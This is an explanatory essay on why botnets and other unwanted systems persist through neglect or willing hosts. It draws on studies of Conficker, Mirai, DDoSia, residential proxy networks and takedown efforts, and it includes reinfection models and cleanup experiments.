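Mixing the two kinds of machine produces a long tail of infections. Suppose that 950,000 of a million infected machines have a half-life of one year, and the other 50,000 have a half-life of ten. In the first year the total falls by 48%. If it kept falling at that rate, about 1,500 infections would remain after ten years. The actual number would be about 26,000, nearly all of them on machines with the ten-year half-life.

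Industrial sites seem to hold a good part of the remaining Conficker infections, and the sinkholes cannot detect infections on networks that have no route to the internet. Carhart and Hoff report that the worm is still spreading between industrial computers in 2026 through the same flaw it used in 2008. The same isolation helps WannaCry, a worm that locked up computers around the world in 2017. A researcher slowed it down by registering a web address that the program checks before it spreads. WannaCry stops if it gets a response from the address, but on a network with no outside connection it never gets one, so it keeps spreading.

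### Why owners do nothing

Owners of infected machines will remove the program if the benefit to them outweighs the time, and perhaps money, that removal takes. For most owners of a machine with Conficker, that benefit is close to nothing.

The first difficulty is that owners may not notice the infection. Dark Reading's *Conficker* reports that the worm steals no data and carries no destructive program, so a home user's computer works more or less as it did before. Botnets also mostly harm people other than the owners of the infected machines. An infected camera can help knock a company's website offline and still show its owner the front door. The company would pay to have the camera cleaned, but it doesn't know who owns the camera and has no access to it.

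Telling the owner helps less than one might hope. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that they had warned customers about Conficker and that some ignored one notice after another. Others did clean their machines and soon caught the worm again. Licensing rules prevented the providers from simply handing out a removal tool, so they had to send people to various websites to find one. For a customer who isn't sure what a worm is, this is a lot to ask. (Both providers ranked well for their peak level of infection, so the notices may still have done some good.)

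Providers also have to weigh the expense, since every support call costs them money. Some may have decided that cleaning up a botnet nobody controls wasn't worth it, which would help explain why national cleanup campaigns made no measurable difference to the decay rate.

The researchers did not interview the owners, so these explanations rest on what providers said and on the apparent incentives. Some of the machines may not have had an attentive owner. The researchers suggest that some of the remaining machines could be forgotten *embedded systems*, which are computers built into other equipment.

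Industrial sites are better documented because someone eventually inspects them. Carhart and Hoff describe how defences weaken in a plant where an infection has caused no obvious trouble. The antivirus subscription lapses, or someone retires the server that delivered its updates. Engineers ask for exceptions to the firewall rules year after year, until the firewall lets almost everything through. When a plant changes owners, the people who knew about earlier infections may leave. Staff who see the alerts learn to ignore them, because removing a worm doesn't seem urgent when it has been on the network for seven years without stopping production.

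In those places the delay may eventually harm the owner. Old computers have little memory and old networks have little capacity, so even a worm that nobody controls can slow them down or crash them. Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, blames Conficker for more damage to industrial companies than the hackers of China, Russia and Iran put together. Dragos sells help with this sort of problem, and his comparison is hard to check, but it is a fair reason not to treat an abandoned worm as harmless.

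### Infected machines attract other infections

A dormant infection also shows that the machine is open to attack. Asghari and colleagues had access to the sinkhole of GameOver Zeus, a newer botnet that criminals used to steal banking details. Over six weeks at the end of 2014, that sinkhole recorded 1.9 million addresses and Conficker's recorded 12 million. About 284,000 addresses appeared in both, which is 15% of the GameOver Zeus total.

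The true overlap may be lower because two computers in one home usually share an address, and a provider can give the same address to several customers over six weeks. When the researchers compared the lists one day at a time, the overlap fell to 6%. This is still high for two infections that were each rare among internet users. Lists of malicious addresses compiled independently by different organisations typically overlap by less than 1%.

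A computer with no updates and no working antivirus is likely to catch both Conficker and GameOver Zeus, in either order, so Conficker need not have let GameOver Zeus in. Conficker does make matters worse by turning updates off. Either way, a provider that ignores Conficker because its creators have gone misses a good way to identify customers whose machines other criminals can use.

### When cleaned machines catch it again

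Removing a program doesn't necessarily fix the weakness that let it in. Companies sometimes call Carhart and Hoff after a second or third expensive cleanup has failed. Sality, for instance, infects program files, including those on shared drives, and one infected file left on a drive can reinfect every computer that opens it.

The standard way to study this is the *susceptible-infected-susceptible* model, which epidemiologists use for diseases that people can catch repeatedly. Each device is either infected or susceptible, and a cleaned device goes straight back to being susceptible. Let N be the number of devices with the weakness and I the number infected. Let b be the number of new infections that one infected device causes each day when all the others are still clean, and c the fraction of infected devices cleaned each day. Then

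daily change in I = b × I × (1 − I ÷ N) − c × I.

The first term is new infections. It shrinks as I grows, because more and more attempts hit devices that already have the program. The second term is cleanup. If c is at least as large as b, the infection dies out. If b is larger, the number of infected devices settles where the two terms cancel, at

I = N × (1 − c ÷ b).

Take 100,000 cameras with the same factory password, and let each infected camera infect another every two days at first, so that b = 0.5. The long-run result depends on the cleanup rate as follows:

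| Infected cameras cleaned each day | Infected in the long run | New infections per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| 25% | 50,000 | 12,500 |
| 40% | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| 50% or more | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, owners clean 12,500 cameras a day, but 50,000 are still infected after a year. Someone who counted only the cleanups would wrongly think the number of infected cameras was falling.

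A single large cleanup doesn't help for long. If defenders cleaned 45,000 of those 50,000 cameras overnight and then stopped, 45,000 would be infected again in about 18 days. Changing a camera's password works much better because it permanently prevents reinfection. At a cleanup rate of 25%, the infection dies out once more than half of the 100,000 cameras have new passwords, even if nobody cleans the others any faster.

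The model also shows how Mozi can hold steady although its typical infection lasts only hours. In that second row, the average infection lasts four days, and the botnet goes on indefinitely. Conficker was dying out, even though its decay rate of 0.009 a week would mean an average infection of 111 weeks, or a little over two years, if it had no new infections after its peak.

Conficker reinfected some machines, so its decay rate is the cleanup rate minus the rate of new infections. The sinkhole's logs would show the same decline if owners cleaned 0.9% of infected machines a week with no new infections, or 2% a week while the worm spread to another 1.1%. Cleanup may therefore have been faster than the 37% annual decline suggests, with new infections offsetting part of it.

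Asghari and colleagues considered epidemic models but decided against them. Such models usually assume constant rates, which is hard to believe over six years, and in some countries quite different settings fitted the data equally well. The fitted numbers are therefore a poor basis for policy lessons. The threshold between an infection dying out and settling at a steady level is more robust, because it depends only on how fast devices become infected compared with how fast they recover.

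### Mirai comes back after a reboot

Mirai, which spread in 2016, infects cameras, routers, video recorders and other similar devices. It originally got in by trying factory usernames and passwords. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) tracked its growth to a peak of 600,000 infections. Its operators used it for *denial-of-service attacks*, in which many machines flood a website with traffic until it stops responding.

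The original Mirai is stored only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removes it. Owners do this by accident, and a power cut can do it for a whole neighbourhood. But restarting doesn't change the device's password, and the device is soon under attack again.

A camera that restarts with its factory password still in place probably won't stay clean for long. NICT, a Japanese government research institute, monitors about 284,000 internet addresses that no machine uses, so anything that arrives there is either a stray reply or somebody looking for a way in. In 2025 each address received about 2.5 million packets (small units of data). Even after setting aside the traffic that probably came from researchers, each address still received several hundred packets a day, or one every few minutes, aimed at Telnet, the old remote-login service through which Mirai spreads. Not all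 of them come from Mirai.

NICT can recognise Mirai's scanning because a number that most programs choose at random is always the same as the address under attack. On that basis, between about 20,000 and 60,000 infected devices were active worldwide on most days in 2025. The count was fairly steady, apart from a brief jump to 166,000 in late September, when Brazil went from 1,204 infected devices to 37,744 in a day. From October the worldwide total gradually fell, at times below the 2024 low of about 27,000. JPCERT/CC's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026) shows that sensors run by Japan's computer emergency centre were still detecting Mirai-type scanning in the year to March 2026.

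Mirai is well below its peak after nine years but hasn't gone away, which is roughly what the model predicts when b stays above c. But the model doesn't explain the September jump, and the counts have the same weakness as Conficker's. In late May and early June 2025, the number of devices in Japan that scanned for Telnet without Mirai's quirk rose to about 12,700 in one day. When NICT checked the video recorders behind much of the activity, it found only about 600 new ones. The rest of the rise was probably the same machines changing address.

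Counts of Mirai alone also understate the problem. NICT saw roughly another 20,000 to 60,000 devices a day worldwide that scanned only for Telnet and lacked Mirai's quirk. NETSCOUT's *DDoS-Capable Botnets* puts the number of machines able to take part in denial-of-service attacks at 819,435 in the first half of 2026. That figure covers all botnet families over six months, so it can't be compared with a daily count of Mirai.

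People are still working on Mirai, whereas Conficker has had nobody working on it since 2009. Mirai's source code is public, and anyone can alter it to exploit a newer flaw. ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity, Expanding* (2026) summarises research by two security companies, Pulsedive and Spamhaus, which found that the number of botnet command servers rose by 24% in the second half of 2025 and attributed much of this to Mirai's descendants. Conficker still depends on a flaw from 2008, so it has fewer computers to infect as old Windows machines are scrapped. The people behind newer botnets can replace lost machines by exploiting newer flaws. In 2025, for example, NICT saw attacks on video recorders through a flaw made public only the year before.

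The infection on each camera still counts as a case of neglect, even though somebody is working hard to reinfect the cameras, because the camera's owner would presumably remove it if shown how.

Police action against an operator can end one botnet without doing much to secure the devices it infected. RapperBot infected mainly video recorders, and when NICT took over one of its unused control addresses in June 2025, about 60,000 machines connected to it. RapperBot's command servers went silent on 7 August, around when American prosecutors announced charges against its alleged operator. By then, a newer botnet called MountBot had already taken over some of the recorders. Since about May, it had been infecting models that RapperBot previously targeted.

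## Telling the two apart in mixed cases

RapperBot had an operator who wanted it to last and thousands of hosts whose owners presumably didn't. In cases like this, it helps to apply the informed-removal test to each party separately. For a host controller, the test is still whether they would keep the software if they knew about it and could easily remove it. For an operator, it is whether they would keep the whole system running if they could end it just as easily. An operator who would end it has usually stopped giving orders already, so in practice the test is whether anyone is still in charge.

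That gives four combinations:

| Host controllers | Operator | Example | If the operator left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | Yes | DDoSia, a volunteer attack network | Members would have no new targets |
| Willing | No | Bitcoin mining | There is no operator to lose |
| Unwilling | Yes | Kimwolf, a botnet made up largely of TV boxes | The program would stay on the boxes, without orders |
| Unwilling | No | Conficker | Its creators lost it in 2009, and the worm stayed |

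Like Mirai's cameras, Kimwolf's hosts count as neglected, no matter how hard Kimwolf's operators work to infect new ones. The table shows each network as uniform, but real networks are often mixed.

### DDoSia, a botnet of volunteers

NoName057(16) is a pro-Russian hacker group that appeared in March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It knocks websites offline with denial-of-service attacks. At first it used unwilling hosts, devices infected with a program called Bobik. About 40% of its attacks succeeded, according to Avast's *DDosia project*, until the group lost the Bobik botnet in early September 2022. It launched DDoSia on 15 September, according to Dark Reading, and began asking supporters to install the attack program themselves.

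To join, a supporter contacts a bot on the messaging app Telegram, receives an access key and a server address, enters both into the program and presses "Start". The program then fetches a list of targets, which the group's administrators choose, and attacks them. According to The Moscow Times' *Pro-Russian Hacker Group Gamifies Cyberattacks on Europe With Crypto Rewards* (2026), half a million successful requests in a day earn a member 50 "dCoins". Members can convert these into cryptocurrency at two roubles each, which makes 50 worth about $1.20. The group also has military-style ranks and rewards members for recruiting others. It has a daily leaderboard too, according to a US indictment described by the Justice Department.

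A computer that draws 100 watts uses about 24 cents' worth of electricity a day at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. After paying for that, its owner keeps roughly a dollar a day for taking part in a crime. For most members, the participation condition probably holds because they support the cause or don't expect anyone to prosecute them. Recorded Future's *Anatomy of DDoSia* likewise describes the group as politically rather than financially motivated.

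SOCRadar's *An Analysis of NoName057(16) and the DDoSia Project* (2026) calls DDoSia a "voluntary botnet" because participants knowingly install the tool. They do, but the test of willingness is what they would do if they knew everything relevant. The group advertises easy money and a chance to help Russia, but doesn't mention that such attacks are crimes, even under Russian law. A member who would quit on learning this doesn't count as willing. Members can also earn more by installing the program on several devices, some of which may belong to someone else. If one is an office computer, the employer is the host controller and would presumably want the program removed.

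Operation Eastwood, a police action from 14 to 17 July 2025, gave members good reason to reconsider taking part. Authorities disrupted more than 100 servers, searched 24 properties and issued seven arrest warrants. They also told 1,100 supporters and 17 administrators that they were criminally liable. Eurojust's *Hacktivist group responsible for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in Europe taken down* (2025) estimates that the group could mobilise around 4,000 users. If all 1,100 supporters were among them, more than a quarter of the members received a warning.

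The group went quiet for five days. Imperva's *Operation Eastwood* found no attacks or target lists between 18 and 22 July. On 23 July the group published new lists, which included Interpol's website, and over the following month it listed an average of 18 sites a day, up from about ten before the operation. (Imperva sells protection against such attacks.)

Over a longer period the rise was smaller. Vot Tak, a news outlet based in Poland, worked with security researchers to count the attack commands that the group sent to members' machines. As The Moscow Times reported, they found 56,231 in the eight months before the operation and 61,666 in the eight months after, an increase of about 10%. (The article also gives monthly averages that imply 22%, but its average for the earlier period doesn't match its own total.)

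These before-and-after counts can't show what would have happened without the police action. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) improved on such counts by accounting for seasonal swings in its study of earlier takedowns of websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. In one of its datasets, attacks fell by about 39% after the first wave of seizures, while the second wave had no clear effect. DDoSia's targets follow political events, so its numbers could easily have risen in late 2025 anyway.

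It is also unclear how many volunteers stayed. NoName057(16) has its own botnet of hundreds of servers, and Imperva thinks new alliances with other hacker groups contributed to the increase. The attacks could therefore have grown while members were leaving. Counting how many of the 1,100 people quit after their warning would give much better evidence of willingness than counting attacks.

Losing the servers set the group back only briefly because it was used to replacing them. Recorded Future found that the group's front-line control servers lasted nine days on average in the year before the operation. Censys' *Investigating the Infrastructure Behind DDoSia's Attacks*, which covers the rebuilt network, reports an average lifespan of two and a half days, with about six servers active at a time.

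### Home connections for rent

A *residential proxy* network rents out the internet connections of ordinary households. The customer's traffic passes through a device in somebody's home, so the website receives the home's internet address instead of the customer's. Some customers use this to copy web pages in bulk, and criminals use it to hide. In one week of June 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw 316 separate groups of attackers using connections it believed came from one network, NetNut (*Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks*, 2026).

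Some households join for the money. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) reports that IPRoyal paid people 20 cents for each gigabyte they relayed, while its rival Honeygain offered $46 a month to someone who shared five gigabytes a day. At IPRoyal's rate, the same traffic would earn $30. This looks like free money because the home connection is on anyway, but the household also takes on risks that are harder to see. A stranger's fraud appears to come from the household's address, websites may block that address, and attackers can use the relay to reach other devices in the home.

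Someone who keeps the app knowing what it does and who uses it is a willing host. Monthly payments don't make a willing host of someone who thinks they are just selling a little spare bandwidth and would delete the app if they learned who was using it. They agreed to something in exchange for the money, but they may not have agreed to what the software does.

Other people accepted terms that they never read. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reports that the proxy-tracking company Spur found code that turns the set into a relay in 42% of the apps available for LG smart televisions and more than a quarter of those for Samsung's. These are shares of the apps on offer, many of which may have hardly any users. An app's maker can say that the owner pressed "accept", but the test is what the owner would do now, regardless of what they pressed.

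The answer may depend on what else the owner would lose. If the app worked just as well without the relay code, nearly everyone would presumably remove the code. But the Superbox, a streaming device that costs about $400, offers more than 2,200 television and streaming services with no monthly fee. According to Krebs on Security's *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025), it requires software that relays other people's traffic. Some buyers who found this out might well accept it to avoid subscription fees. Much like the refinery managers with their hated control software, they would be keeping something they dislike because of what comes with it.

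People who buy a device that was infected before sale haven't agreed to join a botnet. In November 2026, Google and several partners acted against XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that Google concluded Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, had supplied the malware, which loaded when the buyer first turned on the box, and had sold access to criminals. Google put BADBOX 2.0, another botnet whose malware comes pre-installed on TV boxes, at more than ten million devices when it sued the botnet's unidentified operators in July 2025.

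It makes more sense to treat Videostrong, the manufacturer, as the operator of these boxes and the buyers as the host controllers. The buyers own the boxes, pay for the electricity and can always unplug them, which is what Krebs on Security advises for the models most often infected with Kimwolf. Most buyers can't tell that anything is wrong, though, while Videostrong can add or remove software remotely. If only the technical ability to delete the program counted, Videostrong would be a willing host controller of 1.3 million boxes.

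The same relay software can run on devices whose owners agreed to it and on devices whose owners don't know it's there. Google found that XCPE boxes routinely downloaded code from Honeygain, a company that pays people to share their connections. So a student who gets $46 a month and a family that has never heard of Honeygain could be relaying traffic for the same company. You couldn't tell from the number of devices on its network how many of their owners had agreed to take part.

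### The takedowns of 2026

XCPE was the last of several large networks of home devices that companies and governments acted against in 2026. In January, Google took legal action to seize domains belonging to IPIDEA, which had been advertising access to more than 100 million home connections. Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) describes IPIDEA as one of the largest residential proxy networks in the world. *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (Fisher, 2026) reports that Google said afterwards that the whole industry had become a "gray market" that thrives on deception.

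In March, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. The four had hijacked about three million devices in total, CyberScoop reported. Canadian police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator in May, according to Krebs on Security. In July, the FBI seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut, whose network Google estimated to include at least two million devices.

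Adding these figures together would be a mistake, because one box can carry several of the programs, proxy companies resell one another's connections under different names, and IPIDEA's 100 million comes from its own advertising.

Reselling also helps an operator survive the loss of its hosts. After Google's action in January, IPIDEA began buying capacity from its competitors so its customers could keep renting home connections. The owner of an infected box, by contrast, might not notice any change. Google's Play Protect, a security service built into certified Android devices, disabled apps that contained NetNut's code, but many of the cheapest boxes run unofficial versions of Android without Play Protect.

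### Servers that nobody uses

Neglect can keep machines running even without malware. Companies buy servers for a project, the project ends or the person who ran it moves on, and the servers stay on. In 2015 the researchers Jonathan Koomey and Jon Taylor looked at activity records for about 4,000 physical servers and found that 30% had done no useful work for at least six months. When they repeated the study two years later with about 16,000 servers, the share was roughly a quarter. The sample wasn't random, because the records came from a company that sells server-monitoring software, and much business computing has since moved to rented cloud machines.

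Not all of those servers were neglected. A company may keep a spare machine for emergencies, or one that does a single job at the end of the tax year, and a six-month window would include both. The servers that persist by neglect are the ones their owner would switch off if shown the list.

The company is both host controller and operator here, and it pays for the waste, yet the servers stay on. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, an idle server that draws 150 watts uses about $131 of electricity a year. An engineer might spend half a day checking whether anything still depends on it, which could easily cost more than that. The engineer would get no credit for the saving, and would certainly be blamed if a mistake took down the payroll system.

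When a miner who watches the price of bitcoin pays the electricity bill every month, that is fairly good evidence that they want the machine on. An automatic payment that nobody checks is much weaker evidence, because it reflects a decision that somebody made once, perhaps years ago. The payer may still consent, though, since people set up automatic payments so that they don't have to keep deciding. Someone who has forgotten about their backup service may still be very glad of it when their laptop breaks.

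The test works in both cases because it depends on what the payer would want, not on whether they notice the charge. If they would cancel on seeing the bill, the server keeps running through neglect. If they would keep paying, they are a willing participant, even if an unenthusiastic one. A payment they haven't noticed is therefore not consent in itself, though it may match what they want.

An infected router costs its owner almost nothing extra, so the owner may never have a reason to check it. A forgotten cloud server, by contrast, runs only until the bank card paying for it expires, unless someone renews the payment.

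### Neglected programs on willing machines

A system can also run on top of another one that persists for a different reason. Ethereum, for example, is a blockchain that stores programs as well as payments. Suppose somebody published a lottery program on it in 2017 and has since lost interest in it and lost the key that controlled it. The lottery has no operator and may have no players, but its code is still on thousands of computers because everyone who keeps a full copy of Ethereum's current state has to keep the lottery too.

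*Validators* keep Ethereum going, as miners do for Bitcoin. They put down a deposit in Ethereum's currency and earn rewards for proposing and checking new blocks. They take part willingly, but few of them will have heard of the lottery. A validator who deleted it would get a different result from everybody else the next time someone bought a ticket, and could lose rewards. Even without that penalty, most validators probably wouldn't care whether the lottery stayed. Since nobody with the power to remove it wants it there, it persists by neglect on machines whose owners willingly host Ethereum. The same can be true of an abandoned AI agent whose code or money is on a blockchain.

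The lottery will last about as long as Ethereum does. Its own lack of appeal hardly matters, since no validator will leave over one useless program. But if rewards fell so far that the validators quit, the lottery would stop running too.

Kimwolf is an unwanted program that depends on another to spread. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in January that its operators rented home connections from IPIDEA and used them to get behind the household's router, where they looked for devices that accepted commands without a password, including many TV boxes and digital photo frames. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the proxy-tracking company Synthient, found that new Kimwolf infections matched the addresses IPIDEA was offering for rent. After one attempt to take down its control servers, Kimwolf grew from almost no infected devices back to two million in a couple of days.

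IPIDEA and other proxy companies then closed the gap, and Kimwolf broke up into much smaller pieces. Deleting Kimwolf from a TV box but leaving the relay software in place may not have helped for long, because Kimwolf got in through that software. A visitor whose phone contained the relay code could also expose every device on the family's Wi-Fi without knowing it.

### How a host changes category

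People's reasons for keeping a program can change while the program stays the same. If the owner of an infected TV box received the $46 a month that a Honeygain user might earn, they might decide to keep the relay software and so become a willing host. Conversely, if DDoSia stopped paying, its most patriotic members would presumably carry on, but those who joined for the money would have no reason to.

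Learning the facts works differently because the test already assumes that the host controller knows what is running. Strictly speaking, new information shows which category a host was in all along. A Honeygain user who reads about the fraud and deletes the app was never willing in the sense used here, even if the monthly payments made it look that way. The Eastwood warnings may have had both effects. They informed some members that they were breaking the law, and they made staying seem riskier by showing that the police could reach them.

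Loss of interest is the hardest change to see from outside. Someone eagerly installs DDoSia, leaves it running on an old laptop and stops following the war. If they would now delete it, the laptop has gone from willing persistence to neglect without anybody touching it. The forgotten copy may not help the group for long, because members enter a server's address when they join and those servers disappear within days. It would stop working unless it can find the new ones by itself. The same shift to neglect happens when a seeder forgets that BitTorrent is open, but the file remains just as available to everyone else.

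Operators can also come and go without any change in what the owners want. If Google's action against XCPE holds, the boxes that still carry the malware have lost their operator and are in the same position as the machines with Conficker. Such boxes can also acquire a new operator. In January 2026, Kimwolf's operators shared a screenshot suggesting that they had broken into the control panel of BADBOX 2.0, according to Krebs on Security (2026). If they had, they could have sent commands to millions of boxes that somebody else had infected, while the owners kept using them as before.

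## How each kind of system is shut down

Cutting off an operator, as Google did with XCPE, leaves the program on its hosts. To end the system, somebody has to get the people who control those hosts to stop running the program, or remove it for them. Money, law or argument may persuade a miner or a volunteer to stop. The owner of an infected router never chose to run the program, so the same pressure is less likely to work on them.

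### Cutting the reward

People who take part for money should leave when the money stops. The best measurements of this come from the trade in counterfeit medicines and pirated software advertised by spam email. Sponsors ran the shops and took the payments. Independent advertisers, some of whom ran botnets, sent customers to the shops for a commission, typically 40% on medicines. The sponsors and advertisers were willing participants, while the infected computers that sent the spam were neglected hosts.

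When a customer paid by card, the money went from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa to the *acquiring bank*, which held the seller's account. If the customer disputed the charge and the seller had vanished, the acquiring bank bore the loss. Few banks accepted sellers like these, and those that did commonly held back 10% of the seller's income for three to six months as insurance.

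McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (*Priceless*, 2012) followed 40 sponsors for about two years by ordering from them. Of the 676 orders they attempted, 429 went through, and their card issuers identified the bank that received each payment. Only 30 banks handled all 429. Companies whose brands the shops were copying had also begun placing test orders and reporting the sellers to the card networks, which told the acquiring banks to deal with the accounts or face fines. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

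The researchers then looked at what happened the next time they ordered from a sponsor whose account had gone out of use:

| Next order after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid into another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Paid into an account at a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order went through | 18% | 21% |

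Complaints mostly made sellers change banks. The last row barely differs between the two columns. Among sellers of medicines, a smaller share took no more orders after a complaint (13%) than without one (18%). Among software sellers, 38% took no more orders after a complaint and 18% without one, but that 38% is only six accounts out of 16. The brand owners also chose whom to complain about, so this wasn't a controlled experiment.

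Software sellers probably suffered more because one large software company complained about all of them and then about every new account they opened. In late November 2011 a sponsor called OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Someone on a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for this kind of software), and reported a week later that all the software programmes had shut. Two had in fact survived by dropping the large company's products, so it had no grounds to complain about them.

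Medicine sellers found more ways round the problem. One advertiser wrote that "Visa is burning us with napalm" but was still in business. Some sellers replaced brand names with generic ones, so that Viagra became sildenafil citrate. Others tried to screen out test buyers by phoning customers or demanding a scan of their driving licence, and an advertiser complained that customers were now completing only about a tenth of their orders. Sellers also began telling the card networks that they were selling cosmetics or groceries. The share of medicine payments with a false description rose from around 10% in 2010 to about 70% by the end of the study.

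A test order cost a few tens of dollars, while a seller forced to leave a bank could forfeit more than $1 million in held-back income.

Sellers can also ask customers to pay another way, but customers may not switch. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked database of vDOS, a website that sold denial-of-service attacks. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had been paying by conventional means were unlikely to switch.

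The software pays Bitcoin miners directly, so there is no acquiring bank to threaten with a fine. But miners need to sell coins to pay their power bills, so governments could reduce their income by banning exchanges from trading bitcoin for ordinary money. If enough countries did this, the price would presumably fall and much of the mining would stop, though the lower price would still support a smaller network.

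### Raising costs and creating legal risk

A government can make mining more expensive by raising electricity prices, taxing it or seizing machines. In early December 2026, miners worldwide together earned about $19.6 million a day. If they all paid five cents per kilowatt-hour and refused to run at a loss, they could use at most 392 million kilowatt-hours a day. A worldwide tax that doubled the price of power would halve that maximum to 196 million, a large reduction but far from a shutdown.

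A tax in one country has less effect because the difficulty adjustment shifts the lost income to miners elsewhere, as it did after China's ban. Miners can turn machines off within minutes when electricity prices rise, and they can ship them abroad within months, often before a legislature can pass another law.

Networks of volunteers don't have this protection, so the same increase in cost may do them more lasting harm.

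People have to estimate their legal risk for themselves. A DDoSia member who clears a dollar a day makes $365 a year. If that member saw a 1% chance each year of $50,000 in fines and legal fees, the expected loss would be $500, and someone motivated only by money would be better off leaving. Police can create that risk only for people they can identify and reach, and it deters only members who believe in it. More than a thousand supporters received a personal warning during Operation Eastwood, yet the group was publishing new targets within days.

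Prosecutors often get quicker results by putting pressure on a company that the participants depend on. The medicine sellers were abroad and could ignore American trademark law, but they relied on banks that had to comply with Visa. This approach works only if the company cares about obeying the law and is hard to replace.

Botnet operators are willing participants, though the owners of the infected computers are not, and they have replaced many of the companies they lost. When other networks disconnected McColo, a hosting company that served mainly criminals, spam fell by as much as two-thirds. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues) reports that spam returned to normal as the botnets moved to other hosting companies. The operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, got around a takedown by bribing a domain registrar to give back the web addresses they had lost.

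### Buying people out and talking them round

Someone can also offer participants a better use for what they own. AI companies unintentionally did this to Bitcoin miners by paying more for the same power connections. These deals take months to negotiate and years to carry out, but nobody has to force the miners to keep to them.

Deliberately paying miners to stop would be much harder. Every miner who took the money would raise the income of those who didn't, and people might buy machines just to be paid to switch them off. A buyout is more likely to work when the buyer wants something scarce that the seller can't easily replace, such as a connection to the electricity grid.

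Persuasion has to come from someone the participants will listen to. It can work immediately on people who misunderstand what they are doing, such as the Honeygain user who didn't know that criminals were using the connection or the DDoSia recruit who thought the attacks were legal. Someone who understands the facts and supports the cause is much harder to persuade, and may just argue back.

The difficulty adjustment also weakens attempts to persuade miners to stop. If a campaign convinced some of them that mining was wrong, the rest would earn more, giving people without such scruples a reason to join. A campaign aimed at bitcoin buyers would avoid this problem, because a fall in demand lowers every miner's income at once.

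### Telling owners, and cutting them off

These methods have little effect on neglected hosts. An infected camera earns its owner nothing, so there is no income to cut, and the power it uses costs too little to notice. The owner hasn't knowingly broken any law. Replacing an infected computer gets rid of its worm, but owners replace computers when it suits them, and they can't be persuaded to remove a program they have never heard of until somebody gets their attention. So someone has to reach each machine or wait for it to be scrapped, and Conficker's decline of 37% a year shows how long that can take.

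Several governments tried to reach the owners of infected machines. By late 2011 Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national anti-botnet programmes, and Finland had run something similar since 2005. These programmes typically collected the machines' addresses from sinkholes and other sources, passed them to internet providers and offered owners a website or call centre for help removing the infection.

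Asghari and colleagues used Conficker to test whether the programmes sped up the worm's decline. They compared decay rates in countries with and without a programme, using a test that ranks all 62 countries by decay rate and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The p-value was 0.54, meaning that if the programmes made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 54% of the time. The programmes also had no visible effect on how fast the worm had spread or how common it became.

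The programmes may still have helped. Only about seven of the 62 countries had one, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the industry association behind the German centre also told the researchers that much of Germany's work on Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010.

The programmes worked mainly through consumer internet providers, whose networks had most of the infections in these countries, between 64% and 89% in 2010. The Dutch share then fell from 72% to 37% by 2013 because consumer networks there got rid of the worm faster than other networks did, which is at least a hint that the Dutch providers' efforts were working.

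The programmes may have ignored Conficker because it had no operator, although people involved in the German and Dutch programmes said they had sent the sinkhole's data to providers. The providers may not have acted on it. If so, the programmes' weakness was that they could inform providers but couldn't make them or their customers act.

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) describes a later experiment that tested what happens when a provider presses customers to remove an infection. It ran in 2017 and 2018 with a European internet provider that had several million customers. Consumer providers were the obvious place to start because their networks held almost 88% of the addresses where the researchers saw Mirai. This provider could put infected customers in quarantine, also known as a *walled garden*, where they could open only 41 websites, including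 webmail, online banking and antivirus companies. If they tried any other site, they saw a page that explained the infection and listed steps to remove it. Customers could get out by filling in a form about what they had done or by asking the provider's staff, and the provider released anyone still in quarantine after 30 days.

The researchers assigned newly detected Mirai customers at random to quarantine, to an email with the same advice, or to a control group that heard nothing for two weeks:

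| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine plus email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

They counted customers as clean only if their infection also stayed out of sight for the following three weeks.

The email made no measurable difference. Of the 16 people in that group who agreed to an interview, only eight remembered receiving it. This fits the disappointing result for the national programmes, which also relied largely on notifying people.

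Quarantine helped. Out of 100 infected customers, about 74 would have been clean after two weeks without it, and quarantine cleaned up another 18 of the remaining 26. The groups were small, so the true benefit could be much larger or smaller, but a difference in cleanup times this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.036).

The figure was 74% even though nobody had told those customers anything, because Mirai disappears when a device restarts and people sometimes turn their devices off. In the provider's business network, where equipment tends to stay on, only 58% of infected customers were clean after two weeks without being notified, and the median infection lasted 198 hours.

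A restart doesn't fix the password, though, so the devices ought to have caught Mirai again. When the researchers infected seven devices in the laboratory, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet, six caught it again after an average of between two and 47 minutes. But only five of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier reappeared in the infection data over the next five months. Some had reset their routers or left the device unplugged, but that can't explain why the control group also stayed clean. Çetin and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation, and until someone finds one, it would be unwise to assume that devices in homes behave as they did in the laboratory.

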